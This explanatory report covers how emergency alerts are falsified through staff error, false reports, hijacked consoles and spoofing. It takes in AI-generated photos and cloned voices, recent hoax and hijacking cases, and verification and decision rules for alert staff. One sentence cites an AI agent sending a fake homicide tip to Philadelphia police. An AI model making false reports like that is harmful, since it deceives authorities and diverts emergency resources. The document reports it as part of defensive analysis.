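# Securing Emergency Alerts Against Hijacking, Spoofing and AI-Generated Fakes

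## How official warnings reach the public and where they can be falsified

Emergency alerts are short official messages that tell people in a particular place about a danger and what to do about it. Governments send them to mobile phones, over radio and television, through apps and from official social media accounts, and all four channels have carried false warnings. Alerts are meant to make people act before they can check them, which is why false ones do harm. Forgers can now use synthetic media, meaning voice, images, video or text that AI has generated or altered, to copy the voices and official wording that people rely on to judge whether a warning is real.

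The American alert system is the easiest to follow in detail because regulators debate it in public. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs its central gateway, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules for the broadcasters and phone companies that deliver the alerts. President George W. Bush ordered an integrated system in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026), state and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama had sent no broadcast alerts about the storm before it made landfall. Before IPAWS, officials also had to follow a separate procedure for each warning channel.

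### From the first report to the alert console

On the night of October 20, 2026, a chemical that burns the eyes, nose, mouth and skin escaped in Toledo, Ohio, a city of about 265,000 people. According to the Associated Press' *Evacuations and shelter-in-place orders issued in Toledo, Ohio, after chemical release* (2026), at about 10:50 p.m. officials ordered everyone within a mile to leave and told residents up to three miles beyond that to shelter in place. Local news stations reported a smell like plastic, but fog and haze cut visibility, so residents depended heavily on what officials told them.

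A warning about a release like Toledo's starts with a report that officials often have to act on before anyone has confirmed it. The public radio station KRCB (2026) covered one such case in Sonoma County, California, in 2026. First responders heard of a possible gas leak shortly before 4 p.m. A phone alert told people in nearby zones to get indoors while the fire district was still investigating whether the gas was hydrogen cyanide. By 4:51 the city of Sebastopol was emailing residents to say that many of them had received the alert but that no order applied there.

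The report goes to an alerting authority, a public body with permission to issue official alerts. More than 2,000 American authorities, from federal agencies to counties and tribes, use IPAWS. But the Congressional Research Service cites a 2020 finding that local authorities with IPAWS access covered only 70% of the population. Elsewhere, a local official may have to ask the state to send the alert, which delays it.

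Staff at the authority write the message on the alert console, the software and workstation from which they send it. They describe the danger, choose the channels and mark the area. *What the Padden Parkway Hazmat Incident Teaches About Emergency Alerts*, by CRESA, the emergency agency for Clark County, Washington, explains how staff mark the area, using the example of a road crash that spilled acid and sent a vapor cloud drifting southwest. Staff draw a boundary on a map around the area at risk, because urgent instructions to the whole county would confuse people who are in no danger.

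If an alert will be sent through IPAWS, the console then stores it in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), an international data format with fixed fields for the sender, time, type of event, area and instructions. The standards body OASIS maintains CAP, and one scenario in its *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) resembles the Toledo case. An incident commander at an industrial fire sends a single alert that evacuates everyone within half a mile, tells people under the downwind plume to stay indoors and asks aircraft to stay above 2,500 feet.

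CAP also requires the sender to grade the certainty of the event as "observed", "likely" (better than even odds), "possible", "unlikely" or, if the sender cannot judge, "unknown". This grade is a code in the data, so whether the public learns that officials are unsure depends on how someone words the message.

### IPAWS and the channels behind it

The console passes the CAP message to IPAWS, which authenticates the sender and confirms that the message fits the CAP format. IPAWS does not check whether there is a chemical leak, so it sends on any properly formatted report of one from an authorized county.

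One message can go out through many channels at once. This saves time and is also meant to make people more likely to act, since, according to the OASIS scenarios, they see a warning they get through several channels as corroborated. But the channels all repeat one message from one source, so they corroborate it less than they seem to, and a mistake at the console will reach people several times and look confirmed.

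Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) sends official warnings to mobile phones. Most phone companies deliver them by cell broadcast, a one-way transmission from a mobile mast to every compatible phone in range, which doesn't require a list of numbers. Nobody has to sign up, and visitors from other states get the alerts too. Network congestion does not affect cell broadcast, according to Salt Lake County Emergency Management's *Emergency Alerts & Warnings*. Companies join WEA voluntarily, but those that do must cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, with looser rules for older phones and networks.

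A WEA message can hold at most 360 characters, or 90 on older networks. In *A complete message for a chemical fire*, the warning researcher Jeanette Sutton praises an alert from Henderson, Kentucky, that named the agency, the fire, the direction of the smoke and the towns in its path, and told people to turn off the air conditioning, close windows and doors and stay inside. It did all this in fewer than 360 characters. Sutton's one complaint is that the alert had no link to an official page. People who fear a toxic chemical look for more information, and without a link they will find social media commentary or AI.

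WEA carries four kinds of message: imminent threat warnings, AMBER Alerts about missing children, public safety messages with protective advice, and National Alerts, which only the President or the head of FEMA can issue. *Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA)*, an FCC consumer guide, explains that phone companies may let customers block every kind except National Alerts, an exception Congress wrote into law. A false National Alert would therefore reach even people who had blocked the other kinds. They would have only tests to compare it with, because no President has yet used IPAWS for a nationwide emergency alert.

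**Radio and television.** The Emergency Alert System (EAS) carries warnings over radio, television, cable and satellite. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems*, a June 2026 order and set of proposals, describes two ways stations receive them. A station's equipment can collect the CAP message from IPAWS over the internet. It can also use the older relay, legacy EAS. In this relay, one station broadcasts the alert with coded tones that give the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time. Other stations monitor that broadcast, read the tones and, if the alert covers their area, pass it on in turn.

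The cable industry's trade association, NCTA, asked the FCC to phase out the relay, which NCTA traces to the Cold War. The FCC refused after broadcasters and public safety officials pointed out that the relay keeps working when the internet or mobile service fails, as can happen in a large disaster.

**Apps, feeds and official accounts.** IPAWS also posts every public alert to an internet feed, which companies that sign an agreement with FEMA can use to show alerts on their own devices and services. Some official messages don't go through IPAWS. Clark County runs a separate system that contacts people whose addresses fall inside the boundary on the map, and CRESA asks residents to save its phone numbers so that they will recognize a real alert. Toledo's fire department posted its own account of the release online. Many people check an alert they have just received against posts like that,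 which IPAWS does not authenticate.

Other countries have built comparable systems:

- EU-Alert is the European technical standard for cell broadcast warnings, which countries run under their own names, such as NL-Alert in the Netherlands.
- UK Emergency Alerts sends cell broadcast messages to 4G and 5G phones in a chosen area.
- Brazil's Defesa Civil Alerta also uses cell broadcast, so residents need not register.
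- Ukraine's Air Alert is a smartphone app that sounds a siren when the authorities declare an air raid in the user's region, and it needs an internet connection to do so.

### Four ways a warning can be false

The simplest way for a false alert to reach the public is staff error, when someone authorized to send alerts sends the wrong one. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Training needs care for this reason. FEMA requires alerting authorities to send a practice message every month, and FEMA's *Alerting Authorities* instructs them to give it the status "Actual", the same status as a live warning. The practice message stays off the public's phones because it goes to a training version of IPAWS.

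An official channel can also carry a false report. A hoax caller, a faulty sensor or a convincing AI-generated video can persuade honest staff to issue an authentic alert about a leak that doesn't exist. The Sonoma case shows why false reports are hard to rule out. Officials had to send people indoors before they knew what the gas was, or whether there was any.

Hijacking means taking control of a genuine official channel and sending a false message through it. The FCC describes attacks on American radio stations in 2025 and 2026. Intruders broadcast alert tones along with a song full of racial slurs and promotional material. Earlier attackers broadcast a hoax about zombies in 2013, and others sent cable subscribers in Jefferson County, Washington, a false warning of a "radiological hazard". Attackers have also hijacked alert systems in Ukraine and Brazil.

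Spoofing imitates an official source without entering the official system. A forger might post from a lookalike account, clone an official's voice for a phone call or transmit from a false base station, a transmitter that imitates a mobile operator's mast. After a hijacking, the agency has to remove an intruder and may have a record of what went out, whereas after a spoof it may find nothing wrong in its own systems and has to convince the public that it sent nothing.

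### What a digital signature proves

The main technical defense against spoofing is the digital signature, a code attached to a message that shows who holds the signing key and that nobody has altered the message. CISA's *Understanding Digital Signatures*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency, explains the method. For a chemical alert it would run like this:

1. The sender's software puts the alert through a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The string serves as the message's fingerprint. If someone changes "north" to "south" in the alert, the formula gives a completely different string.
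2. The software encrypts the fingerprint with the sender's private key, which is secret. The encrypted fingerprint is the signature, and it travels with the alert.
3. The receiver's equipment makes its own fingerprint of the alert as it arrived.
4. The equipment decrypts the signature with the sender's public key, the openly available partner of the private key, and compares the two fingerprints. If they match, the signer held the private key and the alert is unchanged.

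Anyone can generate a pair of keys and label them with a county's name, so recipients still need a way to tell whose public key they have. A trusted organization called a certificate authority checks the holder's identity, then signs a file, the certificate, that ties the name to the key. CISA compares the certificate to a driver's license.

IPAWS keeps the public keys of all the authorities that send alerts through it and adds its own signature to every alert it issues. Broadcasters' EAS equipment uses the IPAWS certificate to check this signature. A valid signature shows that the alert came from IPAWS and that nobody changed it on the way to the station.

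A valid signature on a leak warning does not show that there is a leak. The signature would be valid even if an operator in Toledo had picked the wrong message or been fooled by a hoaxer. It would also be valid if an intruder had taken over a console that holds the signing key, because the software signs for whoever is using it. CISA says that the security of a signature depends almost entirely on how well the holder protects the private key. Of the four kinds of false warning, a signature check stops only spoofs, and only where the receiving equipment requires a signature. CAP makes signatures optional, FCC rules still let stations air unsigned CAP alerts, and the tones of legacy EAS have little room for a signature.

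The table follows the chemical alert along the chain.

| Link | Open to | Would a signature check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| First report | False report | No, honest staff would sign the alert |
| Alerting authority and console | Staff error, hijacking | No, the console signs what its user sends |
| IPAWS | Hijacking | No, IPAWS would sign the false alert itself |
| Mast to phone | Spoofing | Only if phones had a signature to check |
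| IPAWS to station | Spoofing | Yes, if the station rejects unsigned alerts |
| Station to station (legacy EAS) | Spoofing, or a false alert from a hijacked station | No, the tones carry no signature |
| Station to audience | Hijacking | No, the false audio bypasses the check |
| Apps and feeds | Hijacking, spoofing | Spoofing only, and only if the app checks |
| Official accounts | Hijacking, spoofing | No, ordinary posts carry no signature |

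## Checking a report before warning the public

In April 2026 a wolf named Neukgu dug its way out of a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea, and stayed free for nine days. While it was loose, the city texted residents to be careful, saying the wolf had headed for a nearby intersection. The alert was based on fake photographs. According to Asia Business Daily's *I Did It for Fun*, a man in his 40s had used AI to make pictures of the wolf wandering the streets there, and they had reached the search authorities. Search teams left the hills around the zoo for another district, and officials used the pictures in their briefings.

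Nobody had broken into the city's systems, and the alert would have passed a signature check. The forger may not have been targeting the city, since police allege that he first posted the image in a company group chat, according to the AI Incident Database. AFP's *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026) reports that major media outlets shared it too. An official looking for confirmation would have found many apparent confirmations that all came from the same source.

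Police later identified the man by comparing the photographs with security camera footage from around the zoo. Searchers could perhaps have done the same on the first day. Staff have to make checks like this before anyone opens the alert console. They first call back on a known number, then look for a second independent source, then check a sensor or send someone to look, and then decide whether to issue a warning.

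### What false reports have cost

In August 2025, a series of American universities were targets of swatting, the crime of reporting an invented emergency so that armed police rush to the scene. The Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports* attributes calls to at least 10 universities in five days to an online group named Purgatory. In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against a juvenile who, prosecutors say, chose the targets at random (*Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group "Purgatory"*). No court had ruled on the charges at that point.

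The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) published a timeline of the first call. At about 12:29 p.m. on August 21, a man told the county's 911 center that he was in the university library and a gunman had shot four people. The dispatcher heard gunshots on the line. Officers were inside the library by 12:32, and within five minutes of their arrival further reports had sent police to two more buildings. The university texted its community to "Run. Hide. Fight." Police found nothing in any of the buildings.

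Villanova University in Pennsylvania received its first call the same afternoon, and people fell over chairs and into the mud as they fled an outdoor Mass for new students. CBS News' *Reported active shooter at Villanova University a "cruel hoax," officials say* gives the times at Villanova and puts Chattanooga's alert at just after 1 p.m. Three days later, the University of South Carolina's police took two calls, at 6:30:42 and 6:32:20 p.m., both with noise that mimicked gunfire, according to Musa's *Active shooter report at University of South Carolina was a hoax*. The alert went out shortly after 6:45 (FOX 7 Austin, *University of South Carolina issues all clear after unconfirmed active shooter report*), and the all-clear came just after 8 (Washington Examiner, *No evidence of shooter at University of South Carolina after earlier report*). Two students suffered minor injuries while leaving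 the library, according to the University of South Carolina (2025).

Photographs can have the same effect. On the night of December 3, 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in northwest England, and a picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway lines, learned of the picture at 12:30 a.m. and stopped all trains over the bridge, according to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025). The bridge was intact, but the closure lasted about an hour and a half and affected 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The picture was probably AI-generated, but CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a law firm's commentary, noted two weeks later that nobody had verified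 its origin.

| Place | Report arrived | Official action | All clear | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattanooga | 12:29 p.m. | Alert just after 1 p.m. | 1:51 p.m. | Over 100 officers sent, classes canceled |
| Villanova | 4:33 p.m. | Alert within minutes | 6:32 p.m. | 18 ambulance units sent, a stampede |
| South Carolina | 6:30 p.m. | Alert shortly after 6:45 p.m. | Just after 8 p.m. | Two minor injuries, library shut overnight |
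| Lancaster | 12:30 a.m. | Trains stopped at once | About 2 a.m. | 32 train services affected |

In *What is swatting and is it getting worse?*, David Riedman, who keeps a database of American school shootings, gives a rough estimate that school hoaxes cost police at least about $82.3 million in 2023. *Wave of active shooter hoaxes at universities brings panic, turmoil*, a CNN story carried by KSL, cites a researcher's count of 731 such calls that year. That is around $113,000 a call, though the two figures may not cover the same schools. The older cases in Campus Safety's *School Swatting Threats* mostly cost less, at $15,000 and $25,000 for two in 2015 and $100,000 for one in 2014. The same article describes a hoax in Wichita, Kansas, where a responding officer killed a 28-year-old man and the city paid $5 million to settle the lawsuit.

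It is unclear how many hoax calls use AI. The Chattanooga police chief thought the call there might have involved it, according to WDEF's *New details emerge in UTC false shooting call*, but a caller can play recorded gunshots without AI. APCO International's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) provides better evidence, from a survey of 766 people by the professional association for emergency communications staff. Of these, 641 had dealt with at least one swatting call in the past year, and 262 reported AI-generated voices. The respondents volunteered, so they may have seen more hoaxes than most. They also identified AI by a robotic tone, flat delivery or odd phrasing, so they would have missed good imitations and may have counted some nervous humans reading from a script.

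### Calling back on a known number

Calling back the number on the screen is little use because callers can fake it. In the APCO survey, 549 respondents called this a barrier to checking a report. The number to call has to come from a list made beforehand. CISA's *Managing Swatting in Your Center* (2024) advises 911 centers to store contact details for likely targets, agree on a code word with each, and change it regularly. For a school, Riedman suggests that a supervisor phone the building while the first officers are driving there, and that responders treat the report as real if nobody answers.

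For a chemical leak, the duty officer would ring the plant's control room. A call from someone who claims to be the plant manager, the fire chief or the governor needs to be checked the same way, because a familiar voice no longer proves much. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April, mostly to current and former officials and their contacts. That summer the State Department told its diplomats that someone had imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor had contacted at least five people over the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The department thought the impostor was probably trying to get access to information or accounts. One official told the Associated Press that the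 attempts had failed and weren't very sophisticated.

Researchers have tested whether people can hear the difference, with discouraging results:

- Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes*, played real and synthetic speech to 529 people in English or Mandarin. Listeners caught the synthetic speech 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.
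- Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, tested copies of particular people's voices. Listeners took the clone and the original for the same person about 80% of the time. When they had to say whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified the clones about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic*, found that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human. They judged 62% of the real human voices to be human.

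The three figures come from different software and tasks, so it is risky to read a trend into them. None of the experiments tested a duty officer taking a call on a bad line at night. An officer who knows the fire chief well might do better than these listeners, who mostly heard strangers. But the listeners knew that some of the voices were fake and could give the task their full attention, and voice software has improved since. It would be unwise to count on staff doing much better in an emergency.

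An officer who gets a call from someone claiming to be the fire chief can hang up and dial the chief's stored number, which avoids having to judge whether the voice is real. This only works if someone answers, and reports from the public, such as a stranger's photograph of a bridge, often come with no known number to call.

### Finding a second, independent source

Real attacks in crowded places produce many calls. Riedman writes that the 911 center received more than 100 in the first minute of the 2021 shooting at Oxford High School in Michigan, and that there were over 2,000 about the 2023 shooting at Michigan State University. In an August 2026 notice, the FBI lists a lone report among the signs of swatting and tells people to weigh the signs together. Riedman goes much further and puts the chance that a lone call about a school shooting is a hoax at 99.999999%.

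That can't be taken literally, because nobody has records of a hundred million such calls. The general point is sound for a library at midday, but it's much weaker for a chemical leak at night, when one security guard might be the only witness. It's also weaker in the first few seconds of any emergency, because someone has to call first.

A second report also helps only if it is independent of the first. At Villanova, investigators believe one suspect was behind the initial call and the later calls and messages. South Carolina's two calls, 98 seconds apart, both came from an unknown man. People can also repeat a false report in good faith. In October 2025, the University of Utah (2025) reported that a doctored image on social media and an unconfirmed sighting of a gun had alarmed students, some of whom then told police about a person with a gun on a roof. Police determined that these reports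 were also unfounded.

Before counting reports, staff should ask each caller what they saw or smelled themselves and where they were standing. Matching descriptions of a smell from two people on different streets are stronger evidence than fifty reposts of one photograph. AI agents can also send false reports. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) describes one such case.

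Sorting good reports from bad takes people away from other work. On the fifth day of a search for a missing 11-year-old boy, police in Calgary, Canada, said that false information online, including AI-altered images and videos, was draining resources from the search (The Canadian Press, *Police warn AI images clouding search for missing 11-year-old boy in Calgary*, 2026). Dunmire (2026), in *Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns among police*, reports similar worries about police time after a fabricated picture of a collapsed bridge appeared in Michigan.

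### Looking, or sending someone to look

Two universities targeted in the same wave of hoaxes sent no alert. University of Kentucky police responded within two minutes of the call and used campus cameras to confirm that there was no threat, according to WTOP's *College campuses nationwide rocked by dangerous 'swatting' incidents* (2025). At the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, police immediately checked live video of the library, and a spokesman told The Daily Beacon, the student newspaper, that it had been clear the whole time that this was a hoax.

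The cameras seem to have made the difference. But Knoxville's police also had reason to be suspicious, because they had seen Chattanooga's hoax four days earlier. Neither university has shown that it would have spotted a real gunman outside its cameras' view.

Network Rail had no quick way to rule out the damage, so it sent engineers. The rail minister, Lord Hendy, later told Parliament that the company had treated the image like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. His answer, copied in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), lists other sources staff use to check such reports, including train drivers, cameras and sensors on structures. Staff can check for damage by inspecting the bridge or using these sources, without having to judge whether a picture is fake.

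Gas is harder to check because a camera may not show it and the first person to arrive may breathe it in. Fixed detectors at a plant or a crew upwind with portable instruments can help. Neither gives an instant answer, and a broken detector can raise a false alarm.

### Deciding when to warn

Sometimes the checks will leave the matter open, and someone has to decide anyway. Forecasters and economists use a simple rule for this, called the cost-loss rule. Call the cost of a warning C. This includes lost work, injuries in the rush and whatever harm a false alarm does to trust. Call the loss that a timely warning would prevent L, and the probability that the event is real p. Warning costs C whether or not the event is real. Staying silent costs L, but only if the event is real, so on average it costs p × L. Warning is the better choice when p × L is greater than C, which is the same as:

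p > C / L

Suppose a city is deciding whether to warn people off a road bridge after an earthquake. In this invented example, the warning would cost $200,000 and prevent $2 million of loss if the bridge were failing, so the threshold for issuing it is a 10% chance of failure. Before any photograph appears, officials put the chance of serious damage at 4%, which is too low to justify a warning.

Then a photograph of a broken bridge appears. Its value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the photograph is to appear if the damage is real than if it isn't. Suppose that in 1,000 such earthquakes the bridge is damaged in 40, and a photograph circulates in 24 of those 40 (60%). In the other 960, a misleading photograph, perhaps an old one or one of a different bridge, circulates about 29 times (3%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 20. Of the 53 photographs,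 24 are genuine, so the probability of damage is now about 45%, far above the threshold.

If anyone could fake such a picture in a minute, and misleading photographs followed 30% of the harmless earthquakes, the same 24 real photographs would be mixed with 288 misleading ones. The likelihood ratio would drop to 2 and the probability of damage to 24 in 312, or about 8%, so the same photograph would no longer justify a warning.

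Officials can add further evidence by converting the probability to odds and multiplying by each new likelihood ratio. A probability of 8% is odds of about 1 to 12.

| Evidence | Chance of real damage | Above the 10% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| No photograph | 4% | No |
| Photograph, when fakes are rare (ratio 20) | 45% | Yes |
| Photograph, when fakes are common (ratio 2) | 8% | No |
| The same, reposted by fifty accounts (ratio 1 for the reposts) | 8% | No |
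| The same, plus an independent witness (ratio 5) | 29% | Yes |

The same calculation applies to voices. In the experiment by Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged 62% of real voices and 58% of cloned voices to be human, a ratio of about 1.07. A duty officer's feeling that a caller sounds like a real person should therefore barely change the odds that the voice is real.

The threshold is lower when an alert could prevent more loss. If a campus alert costs the same $200,000 but would prevent $20 million of loss in a real shooting, the threshold is a 1% chance that the attack is real, and a university could reasonably send an alert about a call it thinks is probably a hoax. Riedman's figure, taken at face value, would put that chance at one in a hundred million, so no single call would ever justify an alert. Most of the argument over what universities should have done in August 2025 is about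 the probability that such a call is real, and nobody has measured it well.

Steps that do little harm and are easy to reverse can be justified at a much lower probability than a public warning. Sending an engineer to a bridge takes little effort, so it makes sense even if the chance that the report is true is only 1% or 2%. Stopping trains for an hour and a half in the middle of the night also does little harm compared with letting a train onto a broken bridge. Network Rail's decision looks right by this rule, even though the photograph was false. Texting a whole city about a wolf is harder to take back, so it requires stronger evidence.

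### When checking costs minutes

The serious objection to checking first is that people may die while officials are on the phone. Elizabeth Jaffe, a law professor quoted in the CNN story, says the police have no choice but to respond because "every second matters" in a possible mass shooting. The University of Texas at San Antonio gave a similar reason, "minutes count", for sending two alerts after two hoax calls in one night (UTSA, 2025). CISA tells 911 centers to treat any call as legitimate until someone proves otherwise.

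The cost-loss rule can account for delay. For the earlier photograph, which left a 45% chance of real damage, a perfect check would avoid a needless $200,000 warning in 55% of cases, saving about $109,000 on average. In the other 45%, it would delay a warning that people need. The check is worth waiting for as long as the delay adds less than $240,000 to the damage, or 12% of the $2 million that a prompt warning would prevent. If each minute of delay added 5% of that $2 million, officials could wait a little over two minutes. They could wait hours if a river were rising slowly, but perhaps not at all if a gunman were in a library.

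But the checking and the warning can overlap. Lord Hendy said Network Rail stops the trains and verifies the report at the same time. Riedman's phone call to the school happens while officers are on their way, so it causes no delay. Staff can also draft the warning and mark the area while a colleague makes the call, then send it as soon as the answer comes or a time limit runs out.

The August timings support this reply. South Carolina's alert went out about 15 minutes after the first call, and Chattanooga's about half an hour after officers entered the library, if the CBS time is right. Either interval was long enough for a phone call and a look at the cameras. It's harder to say this of Villanova, whose alert went out within minutes. A check there would have needed a camera feed already open or a contact who answered immediately.

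APCO found that a significant number of emergency centers had no written procedure for swatting calls, and many offered little or no training on them. The Clery Act, a campus safety law, lets American universities check a report before they warn the campus. They must notify the campus immediately "upon the confirmation of a significant emergency" and must publish the process they'll use to confirm one, according to the San Mateo County Community College District's *Jeanne Clery Disclosure of Campus Security Policy and Campus Crime Statistics Act*. They can decide in advance what counts as confirmation, such as a camera view, an officer's report or a second witness.

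Officials can also send a more limited message before they confirm a report. The University of Utah headed its October 2025 notice as an "unverified" report of a person with a gun, which warned people without claiming more than the police knew. For a suspected leak, a first alert might say that crews are investigating a chemical smell and ask people to close their windows, which takes little effort if the report turns out to be false. Officials could wait for an instrument reading before ordering an evacuation.

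Sending no alert also has drawbacks, even when it's justified. The police knew the call was a hoax, so nobody at Knoxville got an alert. Students in a lecture hall in the same library learned about the call from texts and social media, and one told The Daily Beacon that the whole class had felt ignored. A short message saying that police had checked a report and found no threat would have taken almost no effort.

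## Protecting the consoles and staff that send alerts

Calling back on a known number protects officials from a false report, but it doesn't stop an intruder who is already using the alert console, because the intruder doesn't have to persuade any official that there is a leak.

Anyone who controls a single alerting console can send a message to a very large audience in the agency's name. Phones will treat it like any other official alert, often sounding the alarm even when the owner has silenced them. If an app announces emergencies in a recorded voice, it will announce the intruder's message in the same voice, so the intruder doesn't need to clone it. Any digital signature on the message will also be valid.

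An intruder only has to write the words of a fake alert, because the channel supplies nearly everything else that people use to recognize a real warning, such as the sound, the screen layout and the agency's name. In the 2026 hijackings of Brazil's and Ukraine's systems, the wording was odd enough to make people suspicious, but agencies shouldn't count on that, because a chatbot can write a fluent chemical warning in the local language in seconds.

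### Ukraine's Air Alert, November 1, 2026

Late that Sunday, the Air Alert app sent people in Kyiv and other parts of Ukraine false notifications about a radiation hazard, a chemical threat and fighting in the streets. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*, reports that the app had 6.6 million active users as of January 2026, though nobody has said how many of them got the false alerts.

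One message, in Russian, said that Russia might strike with the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads. It linked to the Telegram channel of a previously unknown hacking group called Hitcore Corp. A Recorded Future News reporter in Kyiv received several of the notifications, which used the app's familiar voice, and thought they looked genuine.

i24NEWS's *False Alert* (2026) counts 122 alerts in less than ten minutes. Less than 15 minutes after the first, Ukraine's Air Force told people that someone had compromised the app. "There is no radiation threat!" it wrote on Telegram, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine says public air raid alert app sent false alerts* (2026), and it asked people to follow its own channel for updates.

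The Air Force could do this because it doesn't depend on the app. Its spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, described Air Alert as an additional channel outside the Air Force's own systems, in 24 Канал's *Чи вплинув злам застосунку "Повітряна тривога" на роботу військових* (2026). The military gives the app's team verified information about incoming drones and missiles, so it was also well placed to know that the alerts were false.

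Two Ukrainian companies, Ajax Systems and Stfalcon, run the app with support from the Ministry of Digital Transformation. 24 Канал's *Разработчики приложения "Воздушная тревога" дали подробный комментарий о взломе приложения* (2026) summarizes the statement the companies issued three days later. According to the statement, intruders had broken into the duty operator's workstation and control panel but had not touched the software on people's phones. Engineers, working with ministries and the security services, switched off the servers and the panel, and restored push notifications and the main services within two hours. On November 4 they were still working on the map of incoming threats and auditing the system's security.

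The developers also faced rumors that the hackers had stolen users' locations and spread infected files. They called the reports of infected files a deliberate attempt to make people delete the app, and asked anyone who had deleted it to reinstall it. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation thought the attack itself had a similar purpose, to undermine trust in the warning system, according to Чиренко (2026) in *В ЦПД пояснили, навіщо хакери зламали додаток "Повітряна тривога"*.

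It is much less clear who did it. The Air Force said "the enemy" had probably compromised the app. Hitcore claimed responsibility, and Lenta.ru's *Российские хакеры при помощи флирта взломали приложение воздушных тревог на Украине* (2026) repeats the group's story that it flirted with an administrator and tricked them into downloading a malicious file. That account comes from the hackers through a Russian Telegram channel and a Russian news site, and nobody independent has confirmed it. The group also has good reason to embarrass the people it attacked. The developers' finding fits the story, but it would also fit a stolen password. i24NEWS reports that some commentators took the badly spelled English in the notifications as a sign that private individuals, not the Russian state, were responsible. That is weak evidence, since people working for a state can also misspell English.

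### Russia's emergencies ministry, hours later

A few hours after the Ukrainian alerts, the mobile app of Russia's emergencies ministry displayed false warnings that nuclear warheads were on their way to Russia, with instructions to stock up on food and shelter in basements. DC8044, a self-described independent hacking community based in Kyiv, claimed the attack and said it had got in through the interface that other software uses to communicate with the app. If so, this was a different kind of break-in from the one at the Ukrainian operator's desk.

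The ministry confirmed on Monday that someone had hacked the app. It said this "has not affected and cannot affect" the public warning system, which uses sirens, loudspeakers, text messages, television and radio. Antoniuk cites reports that the false warnings also appeared on channels associated with the ministry and its regional emergency centers. The claim that the hack "cannot" affect the system is hard to accept, because people who have just read about a nuclear launch on those channels may well react differently to the next siren.

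It is also uncertain whether one attack was a reply to the other. i24NEWS thinks it probably was, and infers from the speed of the response that someone already had access to the Russian app and was holding it in reserve. That's plausible, but it's based only on the timing. AsiaOne reported that it was not immediately clear whether the two incidents were linked.

In 2023 the security company Group-IB reported that a group called AnonGhost had compromised Red Alert, an Israeli rocket-warning app, and sent some users a false message about a nuclear bomb.

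### Brazil's civil defense platform, June 19 and 20, 2026

On a Friday night in June, phones in several Brazilian states sounded an "extreme alert" from Defesa Civil Alerta, which normally warns of floods and storms. Most of the messages contained "misantropia" (misanthropy) or a variant like "misantropi4". In Belo Horizonte, the message was a tornado warning with the text "Protect yourself: ALIEN ATTACK. Humans, we have arrived", according to El Litoral's *Brasil* (2026) and Al Bawaba's *'Aliens' send warning of their arrival to thousands in Brazil* (2026). Officials took the platform offline at about 1:30 on Saturday morning.

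Reports of the alerts' reach differ widely. Brasil 247's *Falso alerta da Defesa Civil com termo "misantropia" atinge celulares* (2026), published early that morning, counted four states and the Federal District. El Litoral and Al Bawaba wrote of thousands of people. The government's figure is better and much larger. Wolnei Wolff, the national secretary for civil defense, said the intruders had sent ten alerts to "millions of Brazilians", nine by cell broadcast and one through an older text message system (Sinimbú, *Defesa Civil*, 2026).

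Wolff based the figure of "millions" on the places where people had reported the messages. A precise number may never exist, because cell broadcast keeps no list of recipients, but the figure is plausible, since São Paulo alone has more than 11 million people. By June 25 the count had settled at seven states and the Federal District, according to Bahia Notícias' *Governo do Brasil reformula sistema de alertas da Defesa Civil*. This matches the list in *Defesa Civil aumenta segurança contra hackers e quer novo sistema* (Gabriel, 2026), which includes six state capitals (São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro, Salvador, Belo Horizonte, Curitiba and Rio Branco), towns in Mato Grosso do Sul, and the Federal District.

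The Federal Police opened a preliminary inquiry on the Saturday. *Invasão sistema da Defesa Civil* (Revedilho, 2026) lists possible offenses, with prison terms of up to five years. The police soon found that the alerts came from two accounts authorized to use the national platform, both belonging to civil defense staff in the Amazonian state of Pará. Wolff had earlier said that the first alert came from Paraná, a southern state. Either the finding changed or someone confused the two names.

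As of June 26 the police did not know whether the account holders had sent the alerts themselves or whether someone else had used their passwords. The government suspected outsiders, and investigators were looking into whether the passwords had leaked online.

The government had said that these accounts could send alerts only within their own state, yet messages from Pará accounts reached phones in Curitiba, well over 1,000 miles away. Correio do Brasil's *Ataque Hacker à Defesa Civil* (2026) also quotes Wolff as saying that more messages went out after staff had disabled the login behind the first.

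### CodeRED, November 2025

An attacker can also do harm by stopping real alerts from going out. In November 2025 a ransomware attack, in which intruders encrypt an organization's files and demand payment, disabled CodeRED, a commercial service that American counties and cities use to call, text and email their residents. Officials across the country could no longer use the service to send alerts, though there is no sign that the intruders sent a false one.

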